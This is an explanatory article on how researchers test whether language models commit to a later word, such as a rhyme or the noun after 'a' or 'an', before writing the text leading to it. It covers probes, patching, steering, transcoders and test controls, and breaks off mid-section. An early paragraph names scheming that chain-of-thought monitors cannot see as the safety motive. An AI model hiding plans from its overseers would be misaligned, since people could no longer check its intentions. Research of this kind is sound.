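# Testing whether language models choose a later word before writing the text that leads to it

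## How a language model could commit to a later word

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini write in small units called tokens. A token can be a short word, a piece of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a line break. The models produce one token at a time, from left to right, and cannot go back to change one. This makes some kinds of writing difficult, because an early word depends on a later one. English requires "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "teacher", so choosing the article narrows down the noun. The last word of a rhyming couplet has to rhyme and also make sense after the words before it. People often handle this by thinking of the later word first. Language models can do many such tasks too, but how they do it is an open question. Researchers study it by examining the text that models write and by altering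 the models' internal calculations.

Part of the motive is AI safety. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that overseers can read this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave. But someone who reads only the output cannot see a plan that the model never writes down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, as the danger. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps, so unwritten plans are likely to become more important. Rhymes are harmless, but they are useful for research because everyone can tell roughly which word the model has to reach, and where.

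### From one token to the next

For each new token, the model runs a forward pass, a fixed sequence of calculations. It turns every token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two basic components of the stack. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within each position. The vector at one position after one layer is the model's internal state there. From the last position's state after the final layer, the model computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws a token from this distribution or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and starts the next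 pass.

Nothing in this loop selects a whole phrase; the probability of a line is only the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A later word could still influence the text before it through attention, which lets each position use the internal states at earlier positions but not later ones. The state at the end of a poem's first line stays fixed once computed, and every position in the second line can use it. If that state already represented the word "rabbit", the information would be available throughout the second line, even though the visible text contained no hint of it. This is why researchers focus on the newline position, the line-break token between the two lines of a couplet, which is the last token before the model starts the second line.

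Training can produce such preparation even though it scores the model only on predicting the next token. A prediction late in a text uses states from earlier positions, so an error there also leads the training procedure to adjust the earlier calculations. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) demonstrated this effect on an artificial task. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) occasionally had to output a sum of ten values, each of which depended on a different earlier input. Under ordinary training, it learned to compute each value early, at the position of its input, although the value was of no use there. It did so even when the sum was needed only one time in a hundred, and reached an error of 0.096. When the researchers stopped training from adjusting earlier calculations in response to later errors, the error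 was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 of a model that always answers zero.

### Improvising a rhyme or committing to one

Suppose a prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A good second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The target word is "rabbit", the later word that the model may have chosen in advance. The lead-in is "His hunger was like a starving", the text between the point where the model could commit to the target word and the word itself.

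The model could have improvised this line, meaning that it chose the target word, "rabbit", only on reaching its position, from whatever fit the text so far. It would have written "His hunger was like a starving" because each word continued the story sensibly, without the rhyme affecting the choice. At the last word, attention to "grab it" would have made similar-sounding words more likely, and the sense of the sentence would have made hungry animals more likely. Both effects would have raised the probability of "rabbit".

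Alternatively, the model could have committed to "rabbit" before starting the second line. Its internal state would already represent "rabbit" as the ending, and it would write "like a starving" because a comparison with a hungry animal is a good way to reach that word. A commitment is an internal state, present before the lead-in, that makes the model produce the target word and write a lead-in that suits it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise on this couplet but found evidence of planning.

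Planning and improvising can produce the same line, which is the central difficulty in this subject. An improviser, unlike a planner, risks reaching a point where no rhyming word fits next. For example, no ordinary noun that rhymes with "grab it" fits after "He ate it standing in the". But a fluent writer can often recover by adding a few more words until a rhyme fits, so a successful rhyme is weak evidence of commitment. A model might also do something in between, such as settling on the sound "-abbit" early and the word late, or deciding on "rabbit" halfway through the line, after "like a". In the second case, it has committed to "rabbit" before writing "starving" but after improvising the earlier words.

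### Reading a later word from the internal state

If the text cannot show whether the model chose a later word in advance, researchers can look for that word in the model's internal state. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from that state. The simplest probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which multiplies the state *h* by a table of learned weights *W*, adds a constant *b* for each possible answer, and converts the results into probabilities. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained such probes on 1,000 couplets to predict, from the state at the newline position, the rhyme word that the model would write on average eight tokens later. These probes were far more accurate than probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than predictions based on word frequencies alone.

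A later word can be predictable from a model's internal state even if the model has not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Because the rule is fixed, anyone who reads a 4 from the model's internal state can predict the 6, the 8 and the 10. The model doesn't need to represent 10 in advance, since at each step it only has to add two to the last number.

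In couplets, too, a probe may predict the later word even if the model has not chosen it. The first line's last word largely determines which rhymes are possible, and attention can carry information about that word to the newline position. The state there may therefore encode the sound of "fright" even if no later computation uses it from that position. The probe can then predict "night" because it learned from its training examples that "night" tends to follow "fright".

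In ordinary text, much of what a probe can read about later tokens seems to be a by-product. Wu and colleagues distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something now for the sake of a later position, from "breadcrumbs", where computation for the current token also happens to help with later ones. When they trained models the size of GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) on natural language and blocked the training signal for pre-caching, the models performed only slightly worse. The drop in performance grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. A test on Google's Gemma 2 in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours breadcrumbs. Simple predictors of tokens a few places ahead relied more on what the model computed for its immediate prediction than on what it had pre-cached. Breadcrumbs should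 therefore be the default explanation for a successful probe, but both results concern general text, where a model rarely has to know a particular later word, so a model may still prepare for one when writing a couplet.

### Changing the internal state

A stronger test is to change the internal state and check whether the later word changes too. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and replace the internal state at a chosen position in one run with the corresponding state from the other. If a state from a poem that rhymes on "-ain" makes a poem that rhymes on "-ick" end in "rain", that state carried information the model used.

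Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to a case where probing alone would have suggested planning. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for a second sentence that included a new animal. From the last token of the prompt, a probe could predict which of the four most common animals would appear. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.25. They then replaced the state at that token, in all layers at once, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10 percent of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one. The probe had mostly found information that did not determine the animal, at least from that position. A failed patch is not conclusive either, because the relevant information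 may be at several positions and the patch replaced only one.

Steering is a less precise intervention in which researchers add a direction to the model's internal state at a chosen position to push the output towards something. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) average the states for many first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5, and add the result at a single token. If steering succeeds, it shows that a state at this position can direct the ending. It is weaker evidence of what the model does without steering, because a strong enough push might create a plan that the model would not have formed by itself.

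Both methods treat the state as a whole or move it in one general direction. To find the part that stands for "rabbit", researchers look for features. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that responds to one recognisable concept, whereas an individual neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Researchers find features by training a second network, such as a transcoder. A transcoder receives the same input as one of the model's MLPs and learns to reproduce that MLP's output while keeping almost all of its own units at zero. The few active units tend to be interpretable. Researchers label each one by the texts that activate it most, then set it to zero or amplify it and see how the model's output changes. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the study by Lindsey and colleagues, uses a cross-layer variant, in which a feature can contribute to the output of several later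 MLPs. The reproduction is never perfect, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat its results as hypotheses to be checked by intervening in the original model.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen call a commitment to a later word "latent planning" only if it meets two conditions. First, the model must plan forward, meaning that after receiving *n* tokens, it has a representation of a word or concept that causes it to output that word at some position *n* + *k*. Here *k* is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes in between. Second, the model must plan backward, meaning that the same representation causes it to write a context in which the word fits (one that "licenses" the word).

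Maar and colleagues define the same two terms slightly differently. For them, forward planning means creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token, such as its rhyme sound, and backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. For planning to be successful, they also require that the representations help cause the goal token and that the intermediate tokens make it more likely. A state that encodes "-ight" but influences nothing would count as forward planning under their basic definition, but Hanna and Ameisen would not count it as planning. The causal version is more useful because a probe can easily find information that the model doesn't use. In that version, forward planning is an early internal representation that causes a later word, and backward planning is the use of that representation to shape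 the preceding words so that the later word fits.

A model can plan a later word without using that plan to choose the words before it. Suppose a model is writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" and has reached "Texas". It may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital, so "Austin" did not affect that choice. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that goes on to write "accountant" should first write "an". It has a reason to choose "an" only if it already has some information about the noun.

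One of Maar and colleagues' couplets illustrates backward planning in verse. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers steered the model towards the rhyme "-ain", its favoured ending became "sun and rain". If steering had changed only the last word, the line would have ended "enduring every rain". Steering also changed the words before it to "sun and", which prepare for "rain".

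Backward planning is harder to establish because the same lead-in often suits many different words. In one of the animal stories, "a small, curious" comes before "fox", but "mouse" or "kitten" would have fit equally well. Even a perfect patching result would have left doubt about whether a plan to write "fox" influenced the choice of adjectives.

### Distance and depth

How far ahead a model looks can mean either lookahead distance or lookahead depth. Lookahead distance is the number of tokens between the commitment and the target word. In "is an accountant", a commitment at "is" has a distance of one token. In the carrot couplet, a commitment at the newline position must persist through "His hunger was like a starving", which is at least six tokens. Lookahead depth is the number of dependent future choices that the model must work through, and it can be large even when the distance is zero.

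*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures depth with small route-finding puzzles. For example, a puzzle might have two roads from a start S, one through A and C to E and the other through B and D to F. The model receives a list of these connections and the destination F, and has to name only the first stop after S. The answer, B, is the next token, so the model has to work out within a single forward pass that F is reached from D and D from B. Longer roads add more steps of the same kind, and there is no shortcut because all the roads in a puzzle look alike near the start.

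They count this example as having a depth of three. A tiny transformer they trained from scratch reached a maximum depth of three. GPT-4o reached five after additional training on the puzzles, and a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, with its hidden reasoning switched off, reached seven when given examples in the prompt. The criterion is lenient because any performance reliably above chance counts. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the steps solved puzzles of depth twenty after only 20 training updates. OpenAI's finding about reasoning without written steps suggests that newer models may do better than seven, but the gap between written and unwritten reasoning is large.

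The carrot couplet is much less demanding in this respect. Once the model has picked "rabbit", it can keep that choice in an early internal state, which attention can read as easily after fifty tokens as after five. The model therefore doesn't need a chain of reasoning to carry a word over a long distance. It does need one for a problem that takes many successive steps, and within a single pass all of those steps have to fit into the model's fixed stack of layers.

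## Designing a test and its controls

A model can produce the target word whether it chose that word in advance or only on reaching its position, so a test that only checks for the word can't distinguish the two cases. They differ in the text leading up to the word, and a good test makes that difference large enough to measure.

### Building the test

The tester starts with a constraint, a rule that a finished text either meets or breaks. For example, the model might have to continue "On the way home we" and end the sentence with the word "bridge". This constraint is suitable because it favours some lead-ins over others, as "crossed" prepares for "bridge" better than "walked" does. The model also has to be capable of the task. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that small open models never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but rhymed 78 percent of the time when the prompt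 set up a four-line poem. Because the models could rhyme with the fuller prompt, their failures on the bare one don't show whether they plan.

Next, the tester fixes the target word's position, because a model that can put the word anywhere can write it immediately, with no lead-in. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's small Gemma-2B to use "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens, and the word mostly appeared near the beginning. In texts where the model used "amazing" unprompted, its position was fairly evenly spread. The end of a line or sentence is a better place for the target than a numbered position such as "the eighth word", which a model can miss by miscounting. In *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Chen and Wan (2023) found that GPT-4 produced sentences of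 an exact requested length only 51 percent of the time.

The test must also rule out written reasoning. A model that first writes "rhymes for grab it: rabbit, habit" has the target word in its text and can read it back. Many recent models draft like this by default, often in a section hidden from the user. The tester should switch this reasoning off, check in the provider's usage record that the model used no reasoning tokens, and exclude the model if either step is impossible. Asking the model to answer at once is not enough, because it may still reason in the hidden section. The tester should also reject answers that contain visible preparation, such as a list of rhymes or a discarded first attempt.

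The tester then samples many outputs from each prompt to measure how often the model picks each lead-in. Maar and colleagues drew 50 per prompt. If the model uses a lead-in 60 percent of the time, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test would detect only a large shift.

Repeated sampling also gives evidence about the model's internal state. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model of token-by-token writing in which one step can pass private information, including random choices, to the next only through an explicit memory. An ordinary language model has no such memory beyond what the prompt and the text so far determine, so its state at the end of the prompt is the same for every sample. The samples diverge only once the software has drawn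 different tokens. If 50 second lines end on seven different rhymes, the state at the newline position did not settle the word, although it may have narrowed the choice.

Finally, the tester scores the target and the lead-in separately. The target score is the share of outputs that meet the constraint. The lead-in score can be the share of outputs with a particular opening, or a measure of how strongly the lead-in suggests the target word. To interpret the lead-in score, the tester needs to know what a writer who fully accounted for the constraint would have written.

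### The ideal constrained writer

Let *x* be a possible next word or opening, and let *C* stand for "the constraint is met". The probability that the model writes *x* and then meets the constraint is P(*x* | prefix) · P(*C* | prefix, *x*). The same probability is also P(*C* | prefix) · P(*x* | prefix, *C*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*C* | prefix) gives

P(*x* | prefix, *C*) = P(*x* | prefix) · P(*C* | prefix, *x*) / P(*C* | prefix).

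All the probabilities on the right come from the model writing without the rule. The ideal writer scales the model's ordinary probability of each opening by the chance that the opening leads to the target. Kim and colleagues prove that this writer departs least from the original model among all writers that never break the rule.

Suppose that, without the rule, the model continues "On the way home we" with "walked" 60 percent of the time and "crossed" 40 percent of the time. Suppose also that a sentence with "walked" has a 0.1 chance of ending on "bridge", and one with "crossed" a 0.4 chance. (The numbers are invented.)

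| Opening | Probability without the rule | Chance of then ending on "bridge" | Product | Ideal writer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "walked" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 27% |
| "crossed" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 73% |

The products add up to 0.22, which is P(*C* | prefix). Dividing each product by 0.22 gives the last column. The ideal writer therefore chooses "crossed" almost three-quarters of the time, reversing the model's usual preference.

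An improviser ignores "bridge" when choosing the verb, so it keeps the 60/40 split and reaches the target naturally in only 22 percent of sentences. In the others, it can still force the word in at the end, as in "On the way home we walked through the quiet bridge". If it always does so, it meets the constraint every time, like the ideal writer, and only the verbs differ. Meeting the constraint is therefore weak evidence of planning, but a shift from 60/40 towards 27/73 is evidence that the coming word affected the choice of verb.

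A tester who can see token probabilities can check for a forced ending by looking for a drop at the target word. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that makes "Glasgow" follow "The year begins", which sharply lowers the probability of the sentence. An improviser might instead keep writing until the word turns up. Kim and colleagues expected this strategy to produce longer texts than the ideal writer's, and a small experiment supported that prediction.

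The tester must not discard the failures before scoring the lead-ins. Out of 100 improvised sentences with no forced endings, about 22 would end on "bridge", 6 beginning with "walked" and 16 with "crossed". Keeping only these 22 gives a 27/73 split, which would make the improviser look exactly like the ideal writer. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, sampling from the unconstrained model and keeping only the successes reproduces the ideal distribution. Hanna and Ameisen had a related problem when they removed the rhyme from finished couplets and asked the models to supply it again. Accuracy was close to 100 percent, but they note that this figure was inflated because they had used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully.

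The simplest way to measure the benchmark is to sample continuations of each opening without the rule and count how many end on the target. With 400 continuations, the standard error on a chance of 0.1 is about 0.015. Rare targets need far more continuations. For example, "amazing" appeared in only one of every 435 texts that Gemma-2B wrote unprompted.

Even a perfect 27/73 split would not show how the model produced it. In this test the rule names the target, so the model has only one word to prepare for. A rhyme allows several, and a model might favour openings that keep many rhymes possible without having selected any of them. We can't distinguish that kind of looking ahead from commitment to a particular word using the text alone.

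### How hard the ideal is to compute

Sampling gives an estimate of P(*C* | prefix, *x*), but the exact value is a sum over every possible continuation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of *T* tokens ends in "love". The sum has roughly |*V*|^*T* terms, where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 100,000 and a text of ten tokens give 10^50 terms. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, use a simpler model, a hidden Markov model, which summarises the text so far as one of a fixed number of states. This lets a program reuse partial sums instead of listing every continuation. Partial sums can't be reused this way with a neural language model, because its predictions can depend on any detail of the earlier text.

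Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that no general shortcut is likely to exist. They construct a model that writes *m* random bits, each setting one variable in a logical formula to true or false. If the bits make the formula true, the text ends there. Otherwise it continues for one more token. Every next-token probability is easy to compute. But the probability that the text ends right after the bits equals the number of assignments that make the formula true, divided by 2^*m*, so anyone who could compute it exactly could also count those assignments for any such formula. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard "#P-hard" and know no efficient method for them. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) adds that for models that write token by token, such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate.

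These results limit the model being tested as well as the tester. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and easily checked constraints, no efficient token-by-token model can match the ideal writer, assuming that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve). *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the more concrete example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. Someone who picks the primes first only has to multiply them. A model that must write the number first, with no private memory of the primes, would have to factor it, which is believed to be infeasible for large numbers. Arnon and colleagues point out that a model able to insert tokens anywhere could avoid factoring by writing the primes first and then inserting their product in front of them.

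All of these are worst cases, and couplets are much easier. Pachet and Roy suggest that the hardness explains why models often miss a metre by one syllable, though a model may also be bad at counting syllables. The ideal writer is more useful to a tester as a reference point than as a pass mark. A model that raises "crossed" from 40 to 55 percent falls well short of the ideal, but the rule has still changed its choice of verb.

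### Hiding the constraint

One way to score a lead-in is to remove everything that reveals the constraint and see which word the lead-in suggests. The tester gives a model only "On the way home we crossed the old stone" and asks for the next word. If the model often answers "bridge", the lead-in suits the target. It would rarely answer "bridge" after "On the way home we walked through the quiet", so this control catches endings forced onto a lead-in that doesn't suit them. Maar and colleagues apply it to couplets by deleting the first line and the last word of the second. All their models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance.

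Passing this control shows that the lead-in and the target belong together, but they may do so for a reason other than planning.

### The shared-theme objection

A prompt's topic can influence the lead-in and the target separately. For example, if a model improvises the carrot couplet, its lead-in fits "rabbit" only because the first line suggested both. Even with that line hidden, "like a starving" would still suggest an animal, so the couplet could pass the previous control even if the model hadn't chosen "rabbit" in advance.

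Kim and colleagues observed a theme spreading in this way. They gave a version of GPT-2 the unhappy opening of a story and prompted it to write a happy ending. The sentences in between turned positive abruptly, and sooner than in the ideal writer's stories. The instruction changed the lead-in, but it specified only the mood of the ending, so the shift is not evidence that the model had chosen a particular last word.

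A result on the carrot couplet itself also supports the objection. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the first line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They traced the internal features behind "habit" and found one group that responded to speech sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the final position. The researchers' working hypothesis is that the model improvised by combining sound and theme cues.

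The tester can address this by changing the target word and keeping the topic the same. One prompt could say "end on 'bridge', not on 'towpath'" and the other "end on 'towpath', not on 'bridge'". Both prompts concern the same kind of walk and contain the same two words. If the model writes "crossed" more often when it must end on "bridge", the theme can't explain the difference. When the target already appears in the prompt, the model may merely be responding to its presence there, and Nainani and colleagues label some cases "can't say" for this reason. Using both words in both prompts also deals with this problem. For rhymes, the tester can change the end of the first line while keeping its meaning, for example from "had to grab it" to "had to eat it".

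### Chance, memory and tokens

A success rate is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance. Chen and Wan asked models for a sentence in which one given word, such as "walk", came before another, such as "house". Six open models succeeded between 45 and 52 percent of the time, which is what random ordering would achieve, so their scores are not evidence of partial ability. GPT-4 scored 92 percent. For rhymes, Maar and colleagues estimate chance from how often the hidden-constraint test produces rhyme sounds other than the intended one.

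Experiments on internal states need a baseline too. In one of Jacopin's steering experiments, the probability of the injected word rose 157-fold, but only from about 3 in 100 million to fewer than 5 in a million. The word would still almost never appear in the text, so Jacopin reports absolute probabilities alongside ratios and repeats some experiments with random features and directions. Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off random features sometimes harmed performance, so a drop after switching off a supposed planning feature is informative only if it is larger than the drop from switching off random ones.

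A model can also pass by reciting memorised text. If it has seen a famous couplet many times, it can recite the second line, and the words leading to the rhyme will suit it because the poet planned them. Hanna and Ameisen avoided known couplets by having a model write 985 new first lines on 43 topics. New first lines don't rule out stock endings such as "in the night", which a model can produce as a unit. Lines that recur word for word across many samples are worth checking for memorised text.

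The tester should also check how the model's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, divides the target and the words around it. If the target is long, an internal state may represent only its first token. Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted "acc", the beginning of "accountant", and counted them as planning features. Tokens can also hide the letters and sounds that a constraint depends on, so a model may fail because of spelling rather than planning. The tester should make the same check when comparing models, although Maar and colleagues found that tokenisation did not explain why some of their models rhymed better than others.

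### Forcing a wrong early word

The remaining control tests whether the early word depends on the target or the reverse. A model that writes "an accountant" may have written "an" because "accountant" was coming, or it may have written "an" for some other reason and then chosen a noun to match. To test this, the tester can supply the article that doesn't fit "accountant", as in "Someone who handles financial records is a", and let the model continue. If it writes "bookkeeper", it has changed the noun to fit the article. If it writes "certified accountant", it has kept the noun and added a word that makes the article correct.

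A repair such as "a certified accountant" shows that the model's preference for "accountant" persists after an unsuitable article. It doesn't show that the model chose the word before the article, because the question alone makes "accountant" likely, and a model that doesn't plan ahead could add "certified" after seeing the article. The tester therefore also has to measure which article the model chooses on its own.

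## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun is written

After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article is the only word the model writes before the noun. Since the article is either "a" or "an", the tester can compare the model's next-token probabilities for the two without having to judge whether a line of text suits its ending. This makes the choice of article the simplest test of looking ahead in English, and the one that researchers have studied most closely inside models.

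### Running the test

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of concrete things. A Claude model wrote them, and the researchers removed or rewrote the vague ones by hand. Each prompt contained one completed example, such as a sentence ending in "a therapist", and then the test sentence, such as "Someone who heals sick pets is". Without the example, models often continued with something other than an article. The example's own article could bias the model towards repeating it, so every description is worth running twice, once after an "a" example and once after an "an" example.

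The tester records the probabilities of "a" and "an" and then lets the model continue, since "a" is correct before "certified accountant" or "bookkeeper".

Results for "a" and "an" have to be reported separately. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 need "a", so a model that always writes "a" is right 77 percent of the time without using any information about the noun. The usual measure is recall, the share of items needing a given article for which the model chose it. A model that always writes "a" has a recall of 1 for "a" and 0 for "an". Recall for "an" provides most of the evidence, because "a" is much more common in English and something specific has to lead a model to write "an" instead.

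### Why the article does not reveal a single chosen noun

Suppose a model's possible answers are "accountant" with probability 0.40, "bookkeeper" with 0.35 and "cashier" with 0.25. The model could draw a noun at random with these probabilities and then put the right article in front of it. It would then write "an" 40 percent of the time and "a" 60 percent.

Another way is to add up the nouns without picking any of them:

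P("a") = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, and P("an") = 0.40.

The writer draws the article from these totals and only then draws a noun that fits it. After "a", the noun is "bookkeeper" with probability 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58, and "cashier" with about 0.42. The full phrase "a bookkeeper" therefore appears with probability 0.60 × 0.58, which is 0.35 again. The two methods agree on every phrase as well as on the articles, so no number of samples can tell them apart. In general,

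P(article) = Σ P(noun) · P(article | noun),

where the sum runs over all the nouns. Anyone who knows the right-hand side can choose articles perfectly without having settled on a noun.

In the same example, if the software always takes the most likely token, the summing writer produces "a" and then "bookkeeper", even though "accountant" is the most likely single noun. A tester who expected "an accountant" would wrongly count this as a failure to look ahead, although the writer weighed all three nouns properly.

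An ordinary language model can't randomly choose a different noun for each sample before writing the article, but it could choose the same noun every time. A model that always chooses "accountant" would write "an" in every sample, while the summing model would write it in 40 percent of them. To tell the two apart, the tester needs a separate estimate of the noun probabilities, for example from a prompt that asks for the job title without an article. The nouns that follow the model's own articles can't provide this estimate, because each article has already limited which nouns can follow it.

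Most descriptions in these tests have one obvious answer, which makes the difference between summing over possible nouns and fixing one in advance too small to see. If "accountant" has a probability of 0.95, summing gives "an" 95 percent of the time and a fixed choice gives it every time. High accuracy on such items shows that the model uses information about nouns it has not yet written, but not that it has chosen one.

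### A neuron for "an" in GPT-2

In 2023, researchers made the first attempt to find the source of "an" inside a language model, using GPT-2. They struggled to find a prompt after which the model rated "an" more likely than "a". They gave up on the smallest version but eventually found a prompt that worked for GPT-2 Large. It began with a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree and continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent as the next word. When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon", the model rated "a" more likely.

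They then ran the "lemon" prompt again while setting individual neurons to their values from the "apple" prompt. Setting just one neuron in one of the later MLPs this way recovered half of the difference between the model's scores for "an" and "a", about as much as doing so for that entire MLP. The neuron's output weights pointed strongly in the direction of the token "an". In a sample of about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the model predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active. However, "an" was the model's top prediction only about 1,500 times, while the word occurred 12,000 times.

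This neuron is near the end of the process. It raises the probability of "an" whenever it activates, whatever the reason, and the experiment did not show how information about apples reaches it. The prompt also included the word "apple", so the model only had to read it, whereas a description of the job does not include the word "accountant".

### Noun features in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the earlier step, a representation of the noun itself. They tested five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Recall for "an" rose with size in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models but passed 0.8 only at 14 billion.

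An inability to produce the nouns does not fully explain the small models' failure. Given the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time, and the smaller ones did so fairly often. But a supplied "an" is a clue to the noun, so these results somewhat overstate how well the models could have predicted the noun without it. Recall of "an" also depended on more than size. Among Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, it was consistently higher in the versions without instruction training than in the instruction-trained ones.

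To find out how the successful models chose the right article, the researchers used transcoders to list the features active at "is", before the article. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it raised the output score of the expected noun or its first piece, or if that noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14-billion model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an". The "accountant" features also respond to the word in other contexts, and there was no sign of a separate set reserved for planning.

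They then set a model's planning features to zero on items it had answered correctly, and multiplied those features by five on items it had got wrong. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting raised it sharply, but almost only on items that needed "an". Boosting randomly chosen active features did not help. The asymmetry makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses the upcoming noun mainly to switch to "an" when needed. It also means that a correct "a" is poor evidence of planning, even in a model that can plan.

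Boosting worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models too, so their connections from the noun to the article already worked, but they often did not represent the noun in advance. They had many active planning features on the "an" items they got right and far fewer on those they got wrong. The two smallest models had few in either case, while the largest had many in both.

Most of the interventions' influence on the article must have passed through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". The researchers tested whether boosting "accountant" instead raises "an" directly, which could happen if the internal direction for "accountant" overlaps with the output direction for "an" because the two so often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features at their original values, so that a change could reach the output only directly. The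 effects became much weaker. Zeroing did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it.

This is good evidence that information about a coming noun helps the model choose the article. It is less clear whether the model has committed to that noun. The researchers looked only at features for the noun they expected. Features for "auditor" or "bookkeeper" might also have been active, each making its own article more likely. The model would then be using the summing method from the worked example, and zeroing the "accountant" features would still lower the probability of "an".

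In the main experiment, the researchers measured how the interventions changed the article. In a separate experiment, they boosted the same kind of features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote articles directly. It also suggests that these features indirectly affect the article mainly where the sentence already calls for one, as it does after "Someone who handles financial records is".

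### Verbs, genders and measure words

If models can prepare for a noun in this way, they should be able to do something similar wherever an early word has to agree with a later one. Hanna and Ameisen tested three other cases and got mixed results.

The first test uses subtraction. A prompt such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there" requires "is" if the remaining number is 1 and "are" otherwise. Across 360 such prompts, all the models did well when the answer was "are", which was more common. When the answer was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters made no errors. The features for "1" activated features that promoted "is", and intervening on them affected only the prompts that required "is". Features for larger numbers were harder to find, either because the models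 lack them or because the transcoders missed them.

The second case is Spanish, where "el" goes with masculine nouns and "la" with feminine ones. The researchers gave the models 411 descriptions, such as one of a sea animal with eight tentacles, for which the answer is "el pulpo" (the octopus). Recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect. The researchers found few such features, and those tended to respond to the English word, which has no gender. They suspect that Qwen3 is not very good at Spanish, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger multilingual model would prepare for a noun's gender.

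In Chinese, which Qwen3 handles well, a number needs a measure word before the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Birds, paintings and horses each take a different one. The researchers wrote ten sentences that stop just before the measure word and found features for the coming noun, such as "bird" or "painting". They then weakened the noun features of one sentence and inserted those of another. The smallest model switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20 percent of cases, and the best-performing size did so in 52 percent. When the researchers blocked indirect effects, about half of the influence remained, much more than with "a" and "an". This is probably because many Chinese measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun also promotes the measure word directly. The experiment is small, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to English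 grammar.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues studied the choice of article with a different method, which needs no transcoders and therefore works on many models. They arranged 20 nouns in pairs of the same general kind, with one noun taking "an" and the other "a", such as "eye" and "heart", "elephant" and "whale", and "airport" and "hospital". For each noun, they had Claude write questions that strongly suggest it as the answer without naming it. Each prompt began with two answered questions, one with "a bicycle" and one with "an airplane", to show the model the format.

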